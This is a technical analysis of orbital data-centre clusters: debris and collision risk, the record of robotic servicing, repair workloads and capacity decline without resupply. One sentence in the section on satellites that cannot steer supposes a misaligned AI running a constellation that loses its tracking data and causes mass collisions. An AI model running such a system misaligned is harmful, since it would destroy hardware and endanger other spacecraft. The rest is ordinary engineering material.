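Micrometeoroids threaten the James Webb telescope, but it is too far from Earth for orbital debris to be a concern. In May 2022, a micrometeoroid bent a mirror segment more than engineers had expected from a single hit. The telescope still met its requirements, and NASA now limits how often the mirror faces the direction of travel. Webb's optics are sensitive enough to reveal very small dents, about one or two a month on 25 square metres of mirror, most of which would have no noticeable effect on a radiator.

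In November 2025, Chinese engineers found cracks in a window of the Shenzhou-20 capsule just before its crew was due to return. They suspected that a piece of debris smaller than 1 mm had caused them. The crew came home in another capsule. This remedy depends on having a spare spacecraft and people to launch a replacement.

### What Starlink's clean record covers

By contrast, Forethought reports no confirmed failures caused by debris in about 27,000 satellite-years of Starlink operation. Taken at face value, this puts the rate of fatal strikes below about 1 per 9,000 satellite-years, at 95 per cent confidence.

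An early Starlink satellite has a flat body of roughly 4 square metres, so 27,000 satellite-years amount to about 108,000 square-metre-years. At the Soyuz flux of 0.0034 per square metre per year, those bodies should have taken about 370 hits that could pierce a Soyuz hull. Either the flux is too high for Starlink's orbits, or most satellites survive a small hole, or some fatal strikes went unrecognized. The second explanation probably accounts for much of the gap, because a particle can pass through a satellite's body without hitting anything vital, whereas a coolant tube would fail if pierced. Starlink's record is therefore good evidence that strikes seldom disable compact satellites, but it is weak evidence about large panels full of fluid.

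Some damage may go unconfirmed because nobody inspects a satellite that goes silent and burns up. Strikes are difficult to identify even on the station. Astronauts have photographed several hundred damage sites, mostly 5 mm or larger, through its windows, but smaller marks are hard to attribute to strikes, according to *Observations of MMOD Impact Damage to the ISS*. Hyde and colleagues add that equipment hides most of the inner walls, so the crew could mistake air escaping through a tiny puncture for a leak they already knew about.

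### How an unattended satellite could recognize a strike

Water at three times atmospheric pressure would escape through a 1.3 mm hole at about 70 kg an hour, emptying a loop holding 50 kg in about 45 minutes. Pressure sensors could detect a leak this large early enough to close a valve.

Slow leaks are harder to detect. Turyshev expects a 1 MW cluster to have about 100,000 sensor channels. If software checks each channel every second, it has to ignore any reading within about 6.8 standard deviations of normal to limit false alarms to one every ten days. A slow leak could stay below that threshold for a long time, so the software also has to track the total amount of coolant over days or weeks.

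The satellite's motion can help identify the cause of damage. An aluminium particle 2 mm across, travelling at 10 km per second, delivers an impulse of 0.11 newton-seconds. If it struck 10 metres from the centre of a 5-tonne satellite, the satellite would begin to turn at roughly 2 degrees an hour, which gyroscopes can detect. Turyshev also lists vibration sensors on the panels and infrared images of the radiators as ways to identify the cause. Knowing the cause matters because a weld fault, unlike a strike, could soon cause the same damage on every satellite of the same design.

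### Why a loop loses more than an array

A solar array consists of many strings of cells connected in parallel. Each wing of the station's original arrays has 82 strings of 400 cells, so a strike that burns out one string reduces the wing's power by about 1.2 per cent. The other strings keep working because diodes stop them from feeding current into the damaged one. In an undivided coolant loop, by contrast, pressure pushes all the fluid towards a hole anywhere in the loop.

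Dividing the loop limits how much cooling each leak removes, though it does not reduce the number of leaks. With *n* equal, isolated sections and *N* expected leaks, the expected share of cooling left is exp(−*N*/*n*). The table uses 3.4 expected leaks in ten years, from the first row of the earlier table, and assumes no repairs.

| Division of the 2,500 m² | Expected cooling left after ten years |
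|---|---|
| One loop | 3% |
| 10 satellites, one loop each | 71% |
| 10 satellites, four loops each | 92% |
| 100 panels, each with its own valves | 97% |

Going from one loop to ten brings most of the benefit. More valves add mass and places to leak, so Turyshev derives a best number of panels, which grows with the square root of the time a broken panel stays broken. In an unserviced cluster with a ten-year life, a panel would stay broken for five years on average, ten times as long as if robots replaced it within six months, so the unserviced cluster should have about three times as many panels.

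Heat pipes limit the damage from a puncture because each is sealed, so only the punctured pipe drains. The thin-walled vapour chambers that Gaalema and colleagues propose are still vulnerable, because each covers 2.9 square metres. Squire and colleagues show a hole made by a steel particle of about 0.15 mm in the thin outer sheet of a Shuttle radiator. If one in a hundred of the marks on the Shuttle's radiators came from a particle able to pierce such a chamber, 43 per cent of the chambers would still be intact after ten years. If one in a thousand did, 92 per cent would be. The design needs to be tested by firing pellets at a sample chamber before it is relied on for an unserviced satellite.

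Dividing the cooling system into sections does not protect against a burst tank. In NASA's tests, a 1.7 mm aluminium pellet burst a pressurized composite tank. On the JPSS-1 weather satellite, the main debris risk was at first an exposed part of the propellant tank, so engineers added a cover.

### Satellites that cannot steer

Launches put nearly 2,500 spacecraft into orbit in 2024, a record year, according to NASA (2025). Deploying SpaceX's million computing satellites by 2040 would take an average of about 70,000 a year. Working satellites can avoid one another, but two dead ones cannot. A rough estimate of collisions per year among *D* dead satellites is

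*C* = ½ × *D*² × *S* × *v* / *V*

*S* is the target area that two satellites present to each other, *v* is their relative speed, and *V* is the volume of space they share. A tumbling 100 kW satellite from Turyshev's cluster presents about 250 square metres on average, which gives a pair of them an *S* of about 1,000 square metres. If their relative speed is 10 km per second and they are spread between altitudes of 500 and 1,000 km, each pair has about a one in a million chance of colliding in a year. A thousand dead satellites of this size would have a collision every two years, and ten thousand would have 50 a year.

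For ORDEM 4.0, Matney and colleagues assume that operators of large constellations dispose of 99 per cent of their satellites. At that rate, a million satellites with five-year lives would leave 2,000 dead ones in orbit each year. The number that accumulates depends on altitude. A satellite like Starcloud's takes about four months to fall from 550 km, so about 670 dead satellites would be in orbit at any time, with one collision every four or five years. From 850 km it takes 16 years, so about 32,000 would accumulate, with about 500 collisions a year.

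The dispute over computing satellites above 600 km is mainly about debris. Higher orbits have more room, and Forethought suggests using them to keep congestion manageable. But dead satellites stay there for years, in a region that already has a lot of debris. SpaceX is lowering many of its Starlink satellites for this reason, yet its computing satellites may fly far higher.

Each collision also produces fragments that can cause more collisions, a cascade known as Kessler syndrome. Forethought argues that the risk to each satellite does not grow with the number of computing satellites, which is true of micrometeoroids but not of debris that the constellation itself creates.

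Satellites in tight formations would have the least time to react if a neighbour stopped steering. If a satellite in Google's example cluster lost steering while its speed along its orbit was off by 1 mm per second, it would drift about 17 metres per orbit and could reach a neighbour 100 metres away in about nine hours.

The same calculation would apply to a misaligned AI that kept a constellation running but lost the tracking data it needs to avoid collisions. Once the orbits had drifted out of order, a constellation of 10,000 satellites would lose about 1 per cent of them a year to direct collisions, and one of 100,000 would lose about 10 per cent. A constellation of a million would lose most of its satellites within a few years, even without counting collisions with fragments.

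## The record of robotic servicing in orbit

On most satellites, only a robot could replace a punctured radiator panel or a burnt-out power converter. Robots have towed satellites, refuelled them and replaced a few of their parts, but no robot in orbit has worked nearly as fast as a computing cluster would need.

### Docking, towing and refuelling

Orbital Express, flown in 2007 by DARPA, the American military's research agency, is still the most complete demonstration of robotic servicing in orbit. A servicing craft and a target built to be serviced launched together in March and operated for about four months. The servicer docked with the target, caught it in free flight with a robot arm, transferred fuel several times, and moved a battery and a computer. At first its software paused at each step until controllers approved it, but in later tests it ran whole sequences on its own. In May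 a sensor computer failed while the two craft were apart, and controllers needed about a week to bring them back together.

Northrop Grumman's two Mission Extension Vehicles docked with Intelsat communications satellites in February 2020 and April 2021. Neither satellite had a docking port, so each vehicle pushed a probe into the nozzle of the satellite's main engine and then took over steering. Many geostationary satellites have a similar nozzle. Onboard sensors guided the approach, and controllers approved it in stages. The first vehicle stayed attached for five years, which benefited the satellite's owner but provides little evidence about repeated servicing.

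China's Shijian-21 docked with a dead navigation satellite and in January 2022 towed it to an orbit about 3,000 km above the geostationary belt. In mid-2025 Shijian-25 joined Shijian-21, apparently to refuel it. China has published little about either mission, so outsiders cannot tell how much fuel, if any, Shijian-25 transferred or how much of the work was automatic.

NASA's Robotic Refueling Mission, which began in 2011, practised refuelling on a test box outside the space station. Controllers on Earth used Dextre, the station's two-armed robot, to cut safety wire and unscrew caps. In January 2013 they used it to pump ethanol through the kind of valve that technicians permanently seal before launch. A later box carried liquid methane, but its cooling system failed in 2019 and NASA had to vent the methane without having tried to transfer it.

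These tests were meant to lead to OSAM-1, a spacecraft that would have refuelled the Landsat 7 imaging satellite, which was not designed for refuelling. In March 2024, NASA announced that it was cancelling OSAM-1, whose expected cost had reached about $2 billion. NASA cited cost and technical problems, and said the industry was moving away from refuelling satellites not designed for it.

### Exchanging parts and inspecting wrecks

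Dextre has the longest record of exchanging parts. Since 2008, controllers on the ground have used it to replace batteries, cameras and circuit-breaker boxes, all made with handles and bolts that a robot can grip. It benefits from a nearby crew and a large team on Earth that plans each job. Even 100 exchanges in its 18 years would average fewer than six a year.

ADRAS-J, built by the Japanese company Astroscale, only inspected its target. The target was a three-tonne rocket stage left in orbit in 2009, with no radio, markings or handles. During one approach in June 2024, the onboard software detected a problem and backed the craft away without a command. By November 2024 the craft had come within 15 metres of the stage. A craft like this could find a puncture in a radiator but could not repair it.

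Hubble shows what people can do with a spacecraft designed for repair. Between 1993 and 2009, astronauts replaced instruments, computers, gyroscopes, batteries and solar arrays during 23 spacewalks totaling roughly 330 person-hours.

| Mission | Work done | Target built for service? | Control | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orbital Express, 2007 | Docking, refuelling, part exchange | Yes | Onboard software, with ground approval at first | Several of each |
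| Mission Extension Vehicles, from 2020 | Docking and steering | No | Onboard guidance, ground approval | At least two dockings |
| Shijian-21, 2022 | Towing | No | Not published | One tow |
| Shijian-25, 2025 | Docking, apparently refuelling | Not published | Not published | At least one docking |
| Robotic Refueling Mission, from 2011 | Refuelling tests | Test box with ordinary satellite valves | Ground controllers | A few series of tests |
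| Dextre, from 2008 | Part exchange | Yes | Ground controllers | Probably dozens |
| ADRAS-J, 2024 | Inspection | No | Onboard navigation, ground approval | Several approaches |
| Hubble, 1993 to 2009 | Repair and part exchange | Yes | Astronauts | 23 spacewalks |

### Three launches in 2026

Northrop Grumman's Mission Robotic Vehicle, the most capable servicing robot yet, launched on 21 July 2026 with two seven-jointed arms developed under DARPA's lead. According to DARPA's *Robotic Servicing of Geosynchronous Satellites lifts off* (2026), it will spend a year climbing to geostationary orbit on electric thrusters and is expected to work for more than ten years. Dunn's *Northrop Grumman launches private robot mission to strap jetpacks on aging satellites* (2026) reports that its first task is to attach propulsion packs to three ageing satellites, starting in mid-2027. The programme began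 in 2017 and lost its first contractor in 2019. The vehicle was due to launch in 2024, according to Breaking Defense's *DARPA's robotic servicing spacecraft to finally fly this summer* (2026).

Two other servicers launched that year have already failed. LINK, a three-armed craft built by Katalyst Space, launched on 3 July to catch NASA's Swift telescope, which was sinking towards the atmosphere, and raise its orbit. Dunn reports that software patches fixed LINK's first communication and pointing problems. But a fault in its attitude control persisted, and NASA gave up on the capture in August (Low (2026), *NASA Updates Next Steps for Commercial Swift Boost Mission*). LINK later got within nine miles (about 14 km) of the telescope and photographed it (ABC News (2026), *Rescue satellite gets close to NASA's doomed telescope*). By 23 September it was about to burn up (Smith (2026), *Swift Rescue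 Mission May Not Have Succeeded, But No Regrets*).

Starfish Space launched its first Otter on 1 October for a $15 million NASA mission to inspect dead satellites. A month later the company said it could no longer receive data from the craft (Boyle, 2026, *Starfish Space loses contact with its Otter spacecraft, ending satellite inspection mission*). Yam News (2026) reports that an error in the fault-protection system left the craft's radio off.

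Neither craft reached the difficult part of its job. Both were new designs, and new spacecraft often fail early, so their losses are better evidence about young servicing companies than about robot arms. But a cluster that relies on robots for repairs is also exposed to the robots' failures.

### Four hundred jobs a year per megawatt

Turyshev estimates that a cluster with 1 MW of computing power would need 393 to 419 standard operations a year, taking 560 to 700 robot-hours. Each year's work would take about twice as long as astronauts spent working on Hubble in 16 years. *Robots, Not Astronauts, Will Have to Fix Space Data Centers* (Tomaswick, 2026) reports Turyshev's estimate that keeping a crew of four to six technicians in orbit instead would cost $500 million to $1.5 billion a year. That is 20 to 60 times what Forethought allows for all the computers in a 1 MW cluster.

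Only about 70 of the jobs deal with failures and worn-out parts. The rest are scheduled replacements, most of which install newer computers, storage and network equipment. An operator who only wanted to keep the old machines running could skip these upgrades, leaving about 133 to 154 jobs a year. Robot time would fall much less, to roughly 385 to 520 hours, because pumps, converters and panels take longer to change than computer modules. Older computers would also fail more often, and the extra repairs would offset some of the reduction in work.

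Turyshev assumes that a robot can do 3,500 hours of productive work a year. At that rate, one robot could handle the average workload at 1 MW, but he calls for at least three or four so that one breakdown does not stop all maintenance. At 1 GW, the average workload would occupy 160 to 200 robots. Because failures come in bursts, he plans for robots to be busy only 60 to 70 per cent of the time, which raises the number to between 229 and 333.

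With this many jobs, a small failure rate matters. If *P* is the computing power in megawatts and *s* the success rate, the number of jobs left unfinished each year is

400 × *P* × (1 − *s*)

| Success rate | 1 MW, one year | 1 MW, 12 years | 1 GW, one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 4 | 48 | 4,000 |
| 99.9% | 0.4 | 4.8 | 400 |
| 99.99% | 0.04 | 0.48 | 40 |

Turyshev counts a job as unfinished only if it still fails after the robots have retried it, changed tools and called in another robot. He wants at most one unfinished job in 1,000 for the first megawatt and aims for one in 10,000. A visiting spacecraft or, as a last resort, astronauts would finish those jobs. He sets a much stricter limit for jobs that even they cannot finish. Keeping the chance of any such failure below 5 per cent over 12 years and 4,800 jobs requires a failure rate per job, *p*, of no more than about 1 in 93,000,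 found by solving 1 − (1 − *p*)⁴⁸⁰⁰ = 0.05.

Nobody could visit a cluster cut off from Earth to complete unfinished jobs, though the loss might be tolerable. If each of the 48 jobs in the 99 per cent row blocked a different 5 kW module, the cluster would lose 24 per cent of its computing to unfinished jobs over 12 years. At 99.9 per cent it would lose 2.4 per cent. A jam in a pump or a power distributor could be worse, because each serves many modules.

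The flight record is far too short to establish such rates. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that a robot succeeds at least 99.9 per cent of the time takes about 3,000 consecutive successful jobs, and showing 99.99 per cent takes about 30,000. On a 1 MW cluster, 3,000 jobs would take seven and a half years. Ground tests could reach that number much sooner, but they can't reproduce months of weightlessness.

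### Connectors, charge and swaying booms

In Turyshev's design, a robot has 60 to 90 minutes to replace a 5 kW computer module. Software first checks the spare and moves the old module's work elsewhere. The robot shuts off power and coolant, grips the old module before releasing any connector, pulls it out and inspects the bay. After the robot inserts the new module, automatic tests check for leaks, poor insulation and weak optical signals. The new module then runs a trial workload before joining the cluster.

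The push that seats the module must connect power, optical links and cooling at once, to within a fraction of a millimetre. A coolant coupling must also seal both halves as they separate. A dry joint, which presses the module against a cold plate, can't leak, but it transfers heat less easily. If the contact face measures 60 by 40 cm and a bare metal joint in vacuum passes 500 watts per square metre for each degree of temperature difference, transferring 5 kW requires a difference of 5,000 / (0.24 × 500), or 42 degrees. This is far more than a hot-running accelerator's temperature margin allows. A soft pad that conducts ten times as well would reduce the difference to about 4 degrees, provided that it doesn't tear or stick after years of pressure.

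Turyshev wants tests of the complete assembly because connectors that pass their own tests can still fail when stiff cables, warped frames and a slightly misaligned robot act together. His workload includes about 74 module swaps a year across 200 bays, so each bay would open only four or five times in 12 years. The grippers and tools would take most of the wear because they would share all 4,800 jobs.

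Stored charge is easier to deal with in principle. A capacitor holds ½*CV*² joules, so the 400-volt line that stores 800 joules in Turyshev's example would store only 12.5 joules at 50 volts. But at 50 volts a 5 kW module draws 100 amps instead of 12.5, which requires thicker contacts that take more force to push together. A designer can instead keep the high voltage and drain the line through a resistor in a few seconds. This is dangerous if the resistor breaks and a sensor wrongly reads zero, so Turyshev proposes confirming the discharge with two different kinds of measurement and using a mechanical lock to hold the connector shut until the charge is gone.

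Pushing on a part also pushes the robot back. A 100 kg free-flying robot that pressed on a connector with 50 newtons for one second would drift away at half a metre per second. An arm attached to the satellite would shake the satellite instead, and long structures sway slowly. The natural frequency of a boom falls with the square of its length, so if a 10-metre boom sways once in 2.5 seconds, a 30-metre boom of the same construction takes more than 22 seconds. Robot movements and steering corrections can easily match the timing of such a slow sway and amplify it. Turyshev therefore uses arms mounted on rails or braced beside the part for forceful work, and free-flying robots for inspections.

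### Damage nobody planned for

The work described so far depends on parts being where the drawings show them and coming loose as intended. On Hubble in 2009, a stripped bolt kept astronauts from removing a handrail that blocked an instrument they had come to repair. Engineers on Earth quickly tested whether the rail would break off safely, and then an astronaut tore it loose by hand. A robot following a fixed procedure would have had to stop at the stripped bolt.

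Turyshev considers fully autonomous repair of bent structures and loose cables speculative. A camera may not show which way a torn cable will spring, and the robot may not have a suitable tool. His plan for a stuck connector, an unknown leak or a deformed latch is to use several robots with special tools and, if they fail, to send astronauts for a short visit.

Repair robots can also break. On 27 May 2026, controllers noticed that a joint in Canadarm2, the space station's 18-metre robot arm, was drawing too much current. Spaceflight Now's *Astronauts ‘operate’ on space station’s broken robot arm* (2026) reports that two astronauts replaced the joint on 30 June during a spacewalk of seven hours and 20 minutes. To reach it, they first had to remove the arm's hand and two healthy joints, a 400 kg assembly. The joints were designed to be replaced and NASA kept two spares outside the station,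 but astronauts still had to do the repair. The broken joint will return to Earth for refurbishment.

A computing cluster could avoid some of this by having arms that can reach each other and joints that are easy to swap. Turyshev adds rails, winches and towing points that work without power, so that one robot can drag another to a repair bay. He calculates that if each of four robots works 95 per cent of the time, at least two are working 99.95 per cent of the time. A software fault that disabled all four for 1 per cent of the time would cause about 20 times as much downtime as that figure implies. The 95 per cent figure also depends on broken robots being repaired. Without repairs, if each robot had a 10 per cent chance of failing permanently in any year, the chance of at least two still working after ten years would be only 43 per cent.

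### Better AI or better connectors

One response to these difficulties is that AI will soon handle them, and research on robot manipulation on Earth gives this some support. In work published in 2024, Jianlan Luo, Sergey Levine and colleagues at Berkeley trained robot arms to fit memory modules and solid-state drives into a computer board, among other tasks, by letting them practise while a person corrected their mistakes. After at most about two and a half hours of practice on each task, the arms succeeded in every test trial. In November 2025 the company Physical Intelligence reported that a robot trained partly on its own attempts had made espresso drinks for 13 hours, and that success rates on most of its tasks were above 90 per cent.

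Whether a 90 per cent success rate is enough depends on why the other attempts fail. If failures were independent, at least one of three tries would succeed 99.9 per cent of the time (1 − 0.1³ = 0.999). A robot may correct a slightly wrong grip on the second try, but a bent pin will make all three fail. Even a perfect score is weak evidence of reliability when the test is short.

AI might help more with diagnosis. An AI on a separate, working computer aboard Otter might have found the fault-protection error and switched the radio back on when people on the ground had no way to contact the craft. AI could also plan a new procedure for unforeseen damage and rehearse it in simulation, as Hubble's engineers did with the handrail.

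Turyshev argues that designers should use autonomy where the geometry is known and repeatable, and should not count on general AI to make up for hardware that is hard to maintain. For frequent jobs, he prefers a simple changer, like the machine that fetches tapes in a data archive, to a humanoid robot. Tape libraries are strong evidence for his view. Their manufacturers quote around two million exchanges between failures without any general AI, because every cartridge has the same shape and moves along the same rails. However, tapes need no coolant, and technicians service the libraries.

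The evidence favours Turyshev for routine exchanges. Nearly every part that robots have replaced in orbit was designed to be replaced, and the Mission Extension Vehicles could dock with satellites that had no docking port only because so many satellites have the same kind of engine nozzle. Better AI would matter most for the few jobs that go wrong, and a cluster that no one visits would depend on it for every such job.

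Robotic servicing could do much less for the satellites that companies now plan to launch, which they intend to replace whole. These satellites have no robotic arm, spare parts or connectors designed to be disconnected, so an AI controlling one could not change a pump. A visiting servicer with arms might reach the outside of the satellite and could perhaps attach a propulsion pack, but it would have no safe way into a sealed coolant loop or a densely packed rack of 72 GPUs.

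## How much computing survives without resupply

Without resupply, a cluster's computing power can only fall. How fast it falls depends on dozens of failure rates and on which parts share a pump, a power supply or a satellite. Turyshev combines such rates in a lifecycle model, which he uses to estimate that a 1 MW cluster needs about 400 robot jobs a year. His inputs can also be used to estimate what happens without repair, or when robots have only a fixed stock of spare parts.

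### A megawatt made of 200 modules

Turyshev's reference cluster delivers 1 MW of computing power from ten 100 kW satellites, which he calls nodes. Each node holds 20 replaceable 5 kW computer modules. The cluster keeps an eleventh node in reserve. With robots and spares, it weighs 49 to 75 tonnes.

He gives every kind of part a yearly rate of permanent failure:

| Part | Number | Failure rate a year | Failures a year | Replacement mass a year |
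|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer module | 200 | 12% | 24 | 600 kg |
| Storage module | 700 | 3% | 21 | 32 kg |
| Transceiver | 400 | 2.5% | 10 | 8 kg |
| Network switch | 40 | 8% | 3.2 | 26 kg |
| Power converter | 160 | 1.5% | 2.4 | 48 kg |
| Power-distribution unit | 40 | 3.5% | 1.4 | 56 kg |
| Solar array module | 100 | 1% | 1.0 | 50 kg |
| Battery module | 20 | 4% | 0.8 | 28 kg |
| Pump | 40 | 4% | 1.6 | 48 kg |
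| Valve or thermal controller | 300 | 0.6% | 1.8 | 18 kg |
| Radiator panel | 100 | 0.1% | 0.1 | 15 kg |
| Communications terminal | 8 | 5% | 0.4 | 40 kg |
| Steering, avionics or propulsion unit | 50 | 2.5% | 1.3 | 50 kg |
| Robot unit or set of joints | 12 | 10% | 1.2 | 120 kg |
| Total | | | 70 | 1,138 kg |

All of these rates are design inputs, not measurements from orbit or values derived from a particular accelerator. Turyshev thinks the module rate could be wrong by a factor of two to four, and the whole-node failure rate by a factor of ten.

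The 12 per cent rate for modules may be higher than the 1 to 5 per cent a year that data-centre records suggest for accelerators because a module holds more than one accelerator. NVIDIA Rubin GPUs use 1.8 kW each, so 5 kW is enough for two and their supporting chips, or for nearly three GPUs alone. If a module held three accelerators that each failed at 4 per cent a year, and robots replaced the whole module whenever one failed, about 12 per cent of modules would be replaced each year. An unserviced module could keep working with the other two, so its computing would decline more slowly than the table implies.

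The cluster needs 323 to 349 planned replacements a year in addition to these 70 repairs. If it went without newer computers, storage and network parts, it would need only 63 to 84 planned replacements a year, for ageing converters, batteries, pumps and other equipment.

### No repair

Turyshev applies the 12 per cent annual loss rate continuously to the modules still working, so the share left after *t* years is e^(−0.12*t*), or 55 per cent after five years and 30 per cent after ten. Forethought subtracts 9 per cent of the remaining accelerators each year, which leaves 62 per cent after five years and 39 per cent after ten. The 9 per cent figure comes from Meta's record of interrupted training.

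| Share left without repair | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modules, at Turyshev's 12% | 55% | 30% | 9% |
| Accelerators, at Forethought's 9% | 62% | 39% | 15% |
| Accelerators, at 3% | 86% | 74% | 54% |
| Output of silicon arrays, at 8% | 66% | 43% | 19% |
| Whole nodes, at 3% | 86% | 74% | 55% |
| Modules at 12%, in nodes that fail at 3% | 47% | 22% | 5% |

At Turyshev's rate, accelerators fail faster than the solar array loses power. If 3 per cent of them failed each year instead, a silicon array would limit computing. After ten years, 74 per cent of the accelerators would still work, but the array could power only 43 per cent of the original load.

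When a whole node fails, its working modules are lost too, so the share of computing power left is the share of nodes still running multiplied by the share of their modules still working. Turyshev wants no more than 1 to 3 per cent of nodes to fail each year. At 3 per cent, 74 per cent of the nodes last ten years. With 30 per cent of their modules still working, the cluster has 22 per cent of its original computing power. The reserve node would increase that by at most a tenth.

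Shared parts could make the decline much steeper. The cluster has 40 pumps, 40 power-distribution units and 40 network switches, so each serves five modules on average. Suppose every module depended on one particular pump, distribution unit, switch and converter, with no way around a failed one. The rates would add up:

12 + 4 + 3.5 + 8 + 1.5 + 3 = 32 per cent a year

The last term is the loss of whole nodes. Only 20 per cent of the computing would survive five years, and 4 per cent ten years. Duplicate parts and cross-connections would bring the result back towards 22 per cent. *Risk and Reliability in Space-Based Data Centers*, from CALCE, a reliability centre at the University of Maryland, lists single points of failure in power and communications among the major risks.

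These curves all assume that a ten-year-old part is as reliable as a new one. Pumps and batteries wear out, and Turyshev plans to replace batteries every six years and pumps every ten. He describes wear-out with a Weibull curve, in which the share surviving to age *a* is

*S* = exp[−(*a* / *η*)^*β*]

*η* is the age by which 63 per cent of the pumps have worn out, and *β* sets how close together in time they wear out. With illustrative values of 12 years for *η* and 4 for *β*, wear-out alone would stop 3 per cent of the pumps within five years, 38 per cent within ten and 91 per cent within fifteen. Adding the random failures from his table leaves 79, 41 and 5 per cent working at those ages. With only the constant failure rate of 4 per cent a year, 55 per cent would last fifteen years. A constant rate therefore overestimates an unserviced cluster's survival after about ten years, even if its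 chips still work.

The total computing a cluster delivers over its life may matter more than what is left at the end. For a combined loss rate λ, Turyshev calculates the total over *T* years as (1 − e^(−λ*T*)) / λ. If 12 per cent of modules and 3 per cent of nodes fail a year, a cluster that starts at 1 MW delivers 5.2 megawatt-years in its first ten years and at most 6.7 however long it runs.

### A store that nobody refills

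Turyshev plans to keep 2 to 2.5 tonnes of spares in orbit for each megawatt, enough to cover a six-month wait for deliveries. The failures in his table use 1.14 tonnes a year, which he raises to between 1.3 and 2 tonnes to allow for early failures, seals, cables and forgotten items. Dividing the store by this gives:

- 2 / 2 = 1 year at worst
- 2.5 / 1.3 = 1.9 years at best

The computer modules would run out sooner, because a spare pump cannot replace one. Turyshev's formula for each kind of spare is

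*S* = Λ*L* + *z*√(Λ*L*)

Λ is the number of failures a year, *L* is the wait for a delivery in years, and *z* is 2.33 for a 99 per cent chance of having enough. With 24 module failures a year and a half-year wait, the first term is 12 and the second is just over 8, so the total rounds up to 21 modules. On average, 21 modules last ten and a half months.

Once the spares run out, the cluster declines like an unserviced one. At a failure rate of 12 per cent a year, 61 per cent of its modules would be working five years after launch and 33 per cent after ten, compared with 55 and 30 per cent without any spares. A store of spares sized for regular deliveries therefore adds little working capacity to a cluster that has been cut off for years.

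Spares for ten years would weigh 26 to 44 tonnes, with 13 to 20 tonnes for random failures and 13 to 24 tonnes to replace worn converters, batteries, pumps, robots and panel parts. Many of the worn parts would need replacing only around the tenth year, so a cluster meant to stop then could carry less. It would still need about 277 spare computer modules, more than the 200 it started with. If modules failed twice as often as expected, those spares would last less than six years.

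The store of spares also has to cover the loss of whole nodes. If 1 to 3 per cent are lost each year, ten 5-tonne nodes would need 5 to 15 tonnes of replacements over ten years, which brings the total for spares to between 31 and 59 tonnes. The working hardware itself is 40 to 59 tonnes, so the owner would have to launch about as much mass again in spares.

The alternative is to launch extra nodes and never repair them. If only 22 per cent of the hardware survives ten years, the owner would have to launch 4.5 MW to have 1 MW left, or 180 to 260 tonnes of working hardware. A 1 MW cluster with robots and a ten-year store would weigh roughly 80 to 130 tonnes. The larger cluster would do far more computing in its early years, but the repaired cluster is clearly lighter if the robots work. If modules failed at 3 per cent a year instead of 12, the owner could start with 1.8 MW, weighing 73 to 107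 tonnes. That is about as much as the repaired cluster, and it avoids relying on robots that have not yet shown the success rates Turyshev requires.

After the spares run out, robots could move working computer modules from nodes whose pumps have failed to nodes that have cooling but too few computers. If 30 per cent of modules and 67 per cent of pumps still worked after ten years, random pairing would leave only about 20 per cent of modules both working and cooled. Rearranging them could put nearly all of the working 30 per cent to use. Turyshev also expects robots to salvage motors, sensors, connectors and controllers from failed units.

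Nobody can make advanced chips off Earth, and Turyshev describes semiconductor manufacturing in orbit as an extremely ambitious industry in its own right. Salvage can make a supply of accelerators last longer, but it cannot produce new ones, so the supply eventually runs out.

### With regular deliveries

Turyshev puts the cargo needed to sustain 1 MW at 5.3 to 9 tonnes a year, or 6.6 tonnes in his central case:

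| Cargo | Tonnes a year |
|---|---|
| Random failures | 1.3 to 2.0 |
| Lost nodes | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| Planned replacements | 2.9 to 4.0 |
| Propellant, coolant and other supplies | 0.1 to 0.5 |
| Packaging | 0.5 to 1.0 |

About 1.6 tonnes of the replacements planned each year are newer computers, storage and network parts. Without them, the cluster needs 3.7 to 7.4 tonnes a year. Including them, a 1 GW cluster would need 14.5 to 24.7 tonnes a day.

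If the six-month wait for deliveries varied by three months either way (one standard deviation), the store would need 29 modules instead of 21 for about the same confidence. The reserve node covers the largest losses until a replacement arrives. In Turyshev's example, the cluster loses one node every five years. Waiting 180 days for each replacement would reduce its computing by about 1 per cent, while switching on a reserve within a day would limit the loss to about 0.005 per cent.

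Companies now plan to replace whole satellites. Replacing ten 5-tonne satellites every four years requires 12.5 tonnes of cargo per megawatt a year, ten times as much as replacing only the computer modules. This approach needs no robots, but if launches stop, the cluster's computing capacity declines along the unserviced curve from that day.

### How one fault could end everything

Independent failures gradually reduce a cluster's capacity, but they are very unlikely to disable every node. If each of ten nodes fails independently at 3 per cent a year, each has a 26 per cent chance of failing within ten years. The chance that all ten fail in that time is 0.26¹⁰, or about one in 700,000.

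Turyshev's limit for common-cause failures, single events that could disable a large part of the cluster, is about one in a thousand years. If such an event disabled every node permanently, the chance of total loss within ten years would be 1 per cent, roughly 7,000 times the chance from independent failures. Such events would hardly change the expected amount of surviving computing, because they would add only 0.1 percentage points to a loss rate of 15 per cent a year. An estimate of average capacity can therefore look reassuring even if it leaves out the most likely cause of total loss.

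Turyshev's formula for permanent losses is

λ(total) = λ(independent) + φ × λ(shared)

φ is the fraction of the cluster that the shared event removes. A bad software update, a stolen control key, a flaw in one production batch, a solar storm and a cloud of debris can each affect many nodes. The flaw that SpaceX found in some early Starlink satellites in 2024 is a real case. According to Via Satellite's *SpaceX Details Plan to Actively Deorbit 100 Starlink Satellites* (2024), about 100 satellites shared it, and SpaceX decided to bring them down while they were still working. SpaceX could retire them safely because it had people to find the pattern and many other satellites in service.

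Ordinary stores of spares offer little protection against shared failures, which disable many parts at once. If contaminated coolant ruined all 40 pumps, the cluster would immediately need 40 replacements, as many as independent failures would use in 25 years. Spares from the same production batch could also have the same flaw as the parts they replace. Turyshev recommends keeping a complete extra set of parts for each shared failure that the cluster could not otherwise work around.

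Separating the nodes reduces φ. Each node can have its own power, coolant and control electronics, and builders can mix production batches. Operators can send an update to one node, watch it for a while, and update the others only if nothing goes wrong. This can limit the loss from a bad update to a tenth of the cluster, though it does not make a bad update less likely. Smaller nodes would limit the loss further but would require more thrusters, antennas and control computers per megawatt.

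Some faults would go undetected through any trial period, as the defect in the Titan supercomputer's GPU cards did. Ten separate nodes with the same card would all have had the defect. A cut-off cluster could stop updating its software, which would prevent bad updates but leave every node with the same existing bugs. Protecting against a hidden flaw requires nodes with different hardware and software, which mass production discourages.

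### Which numbers matter most

The table starts from the unserviced case in which 22 per cent of the computing survives ten years, and changes one input at a time. It assumes that the arrays still supply enough power.

| Input | Range | Computing left after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Module failure rate | 3% to 24% a year | 55% to 7% |
| Ways around failed pumps, switches and power units | Complete to none | 22% to 4% |
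| Loss of whole nodes | 1% to 10% a year | 27% to 11% |
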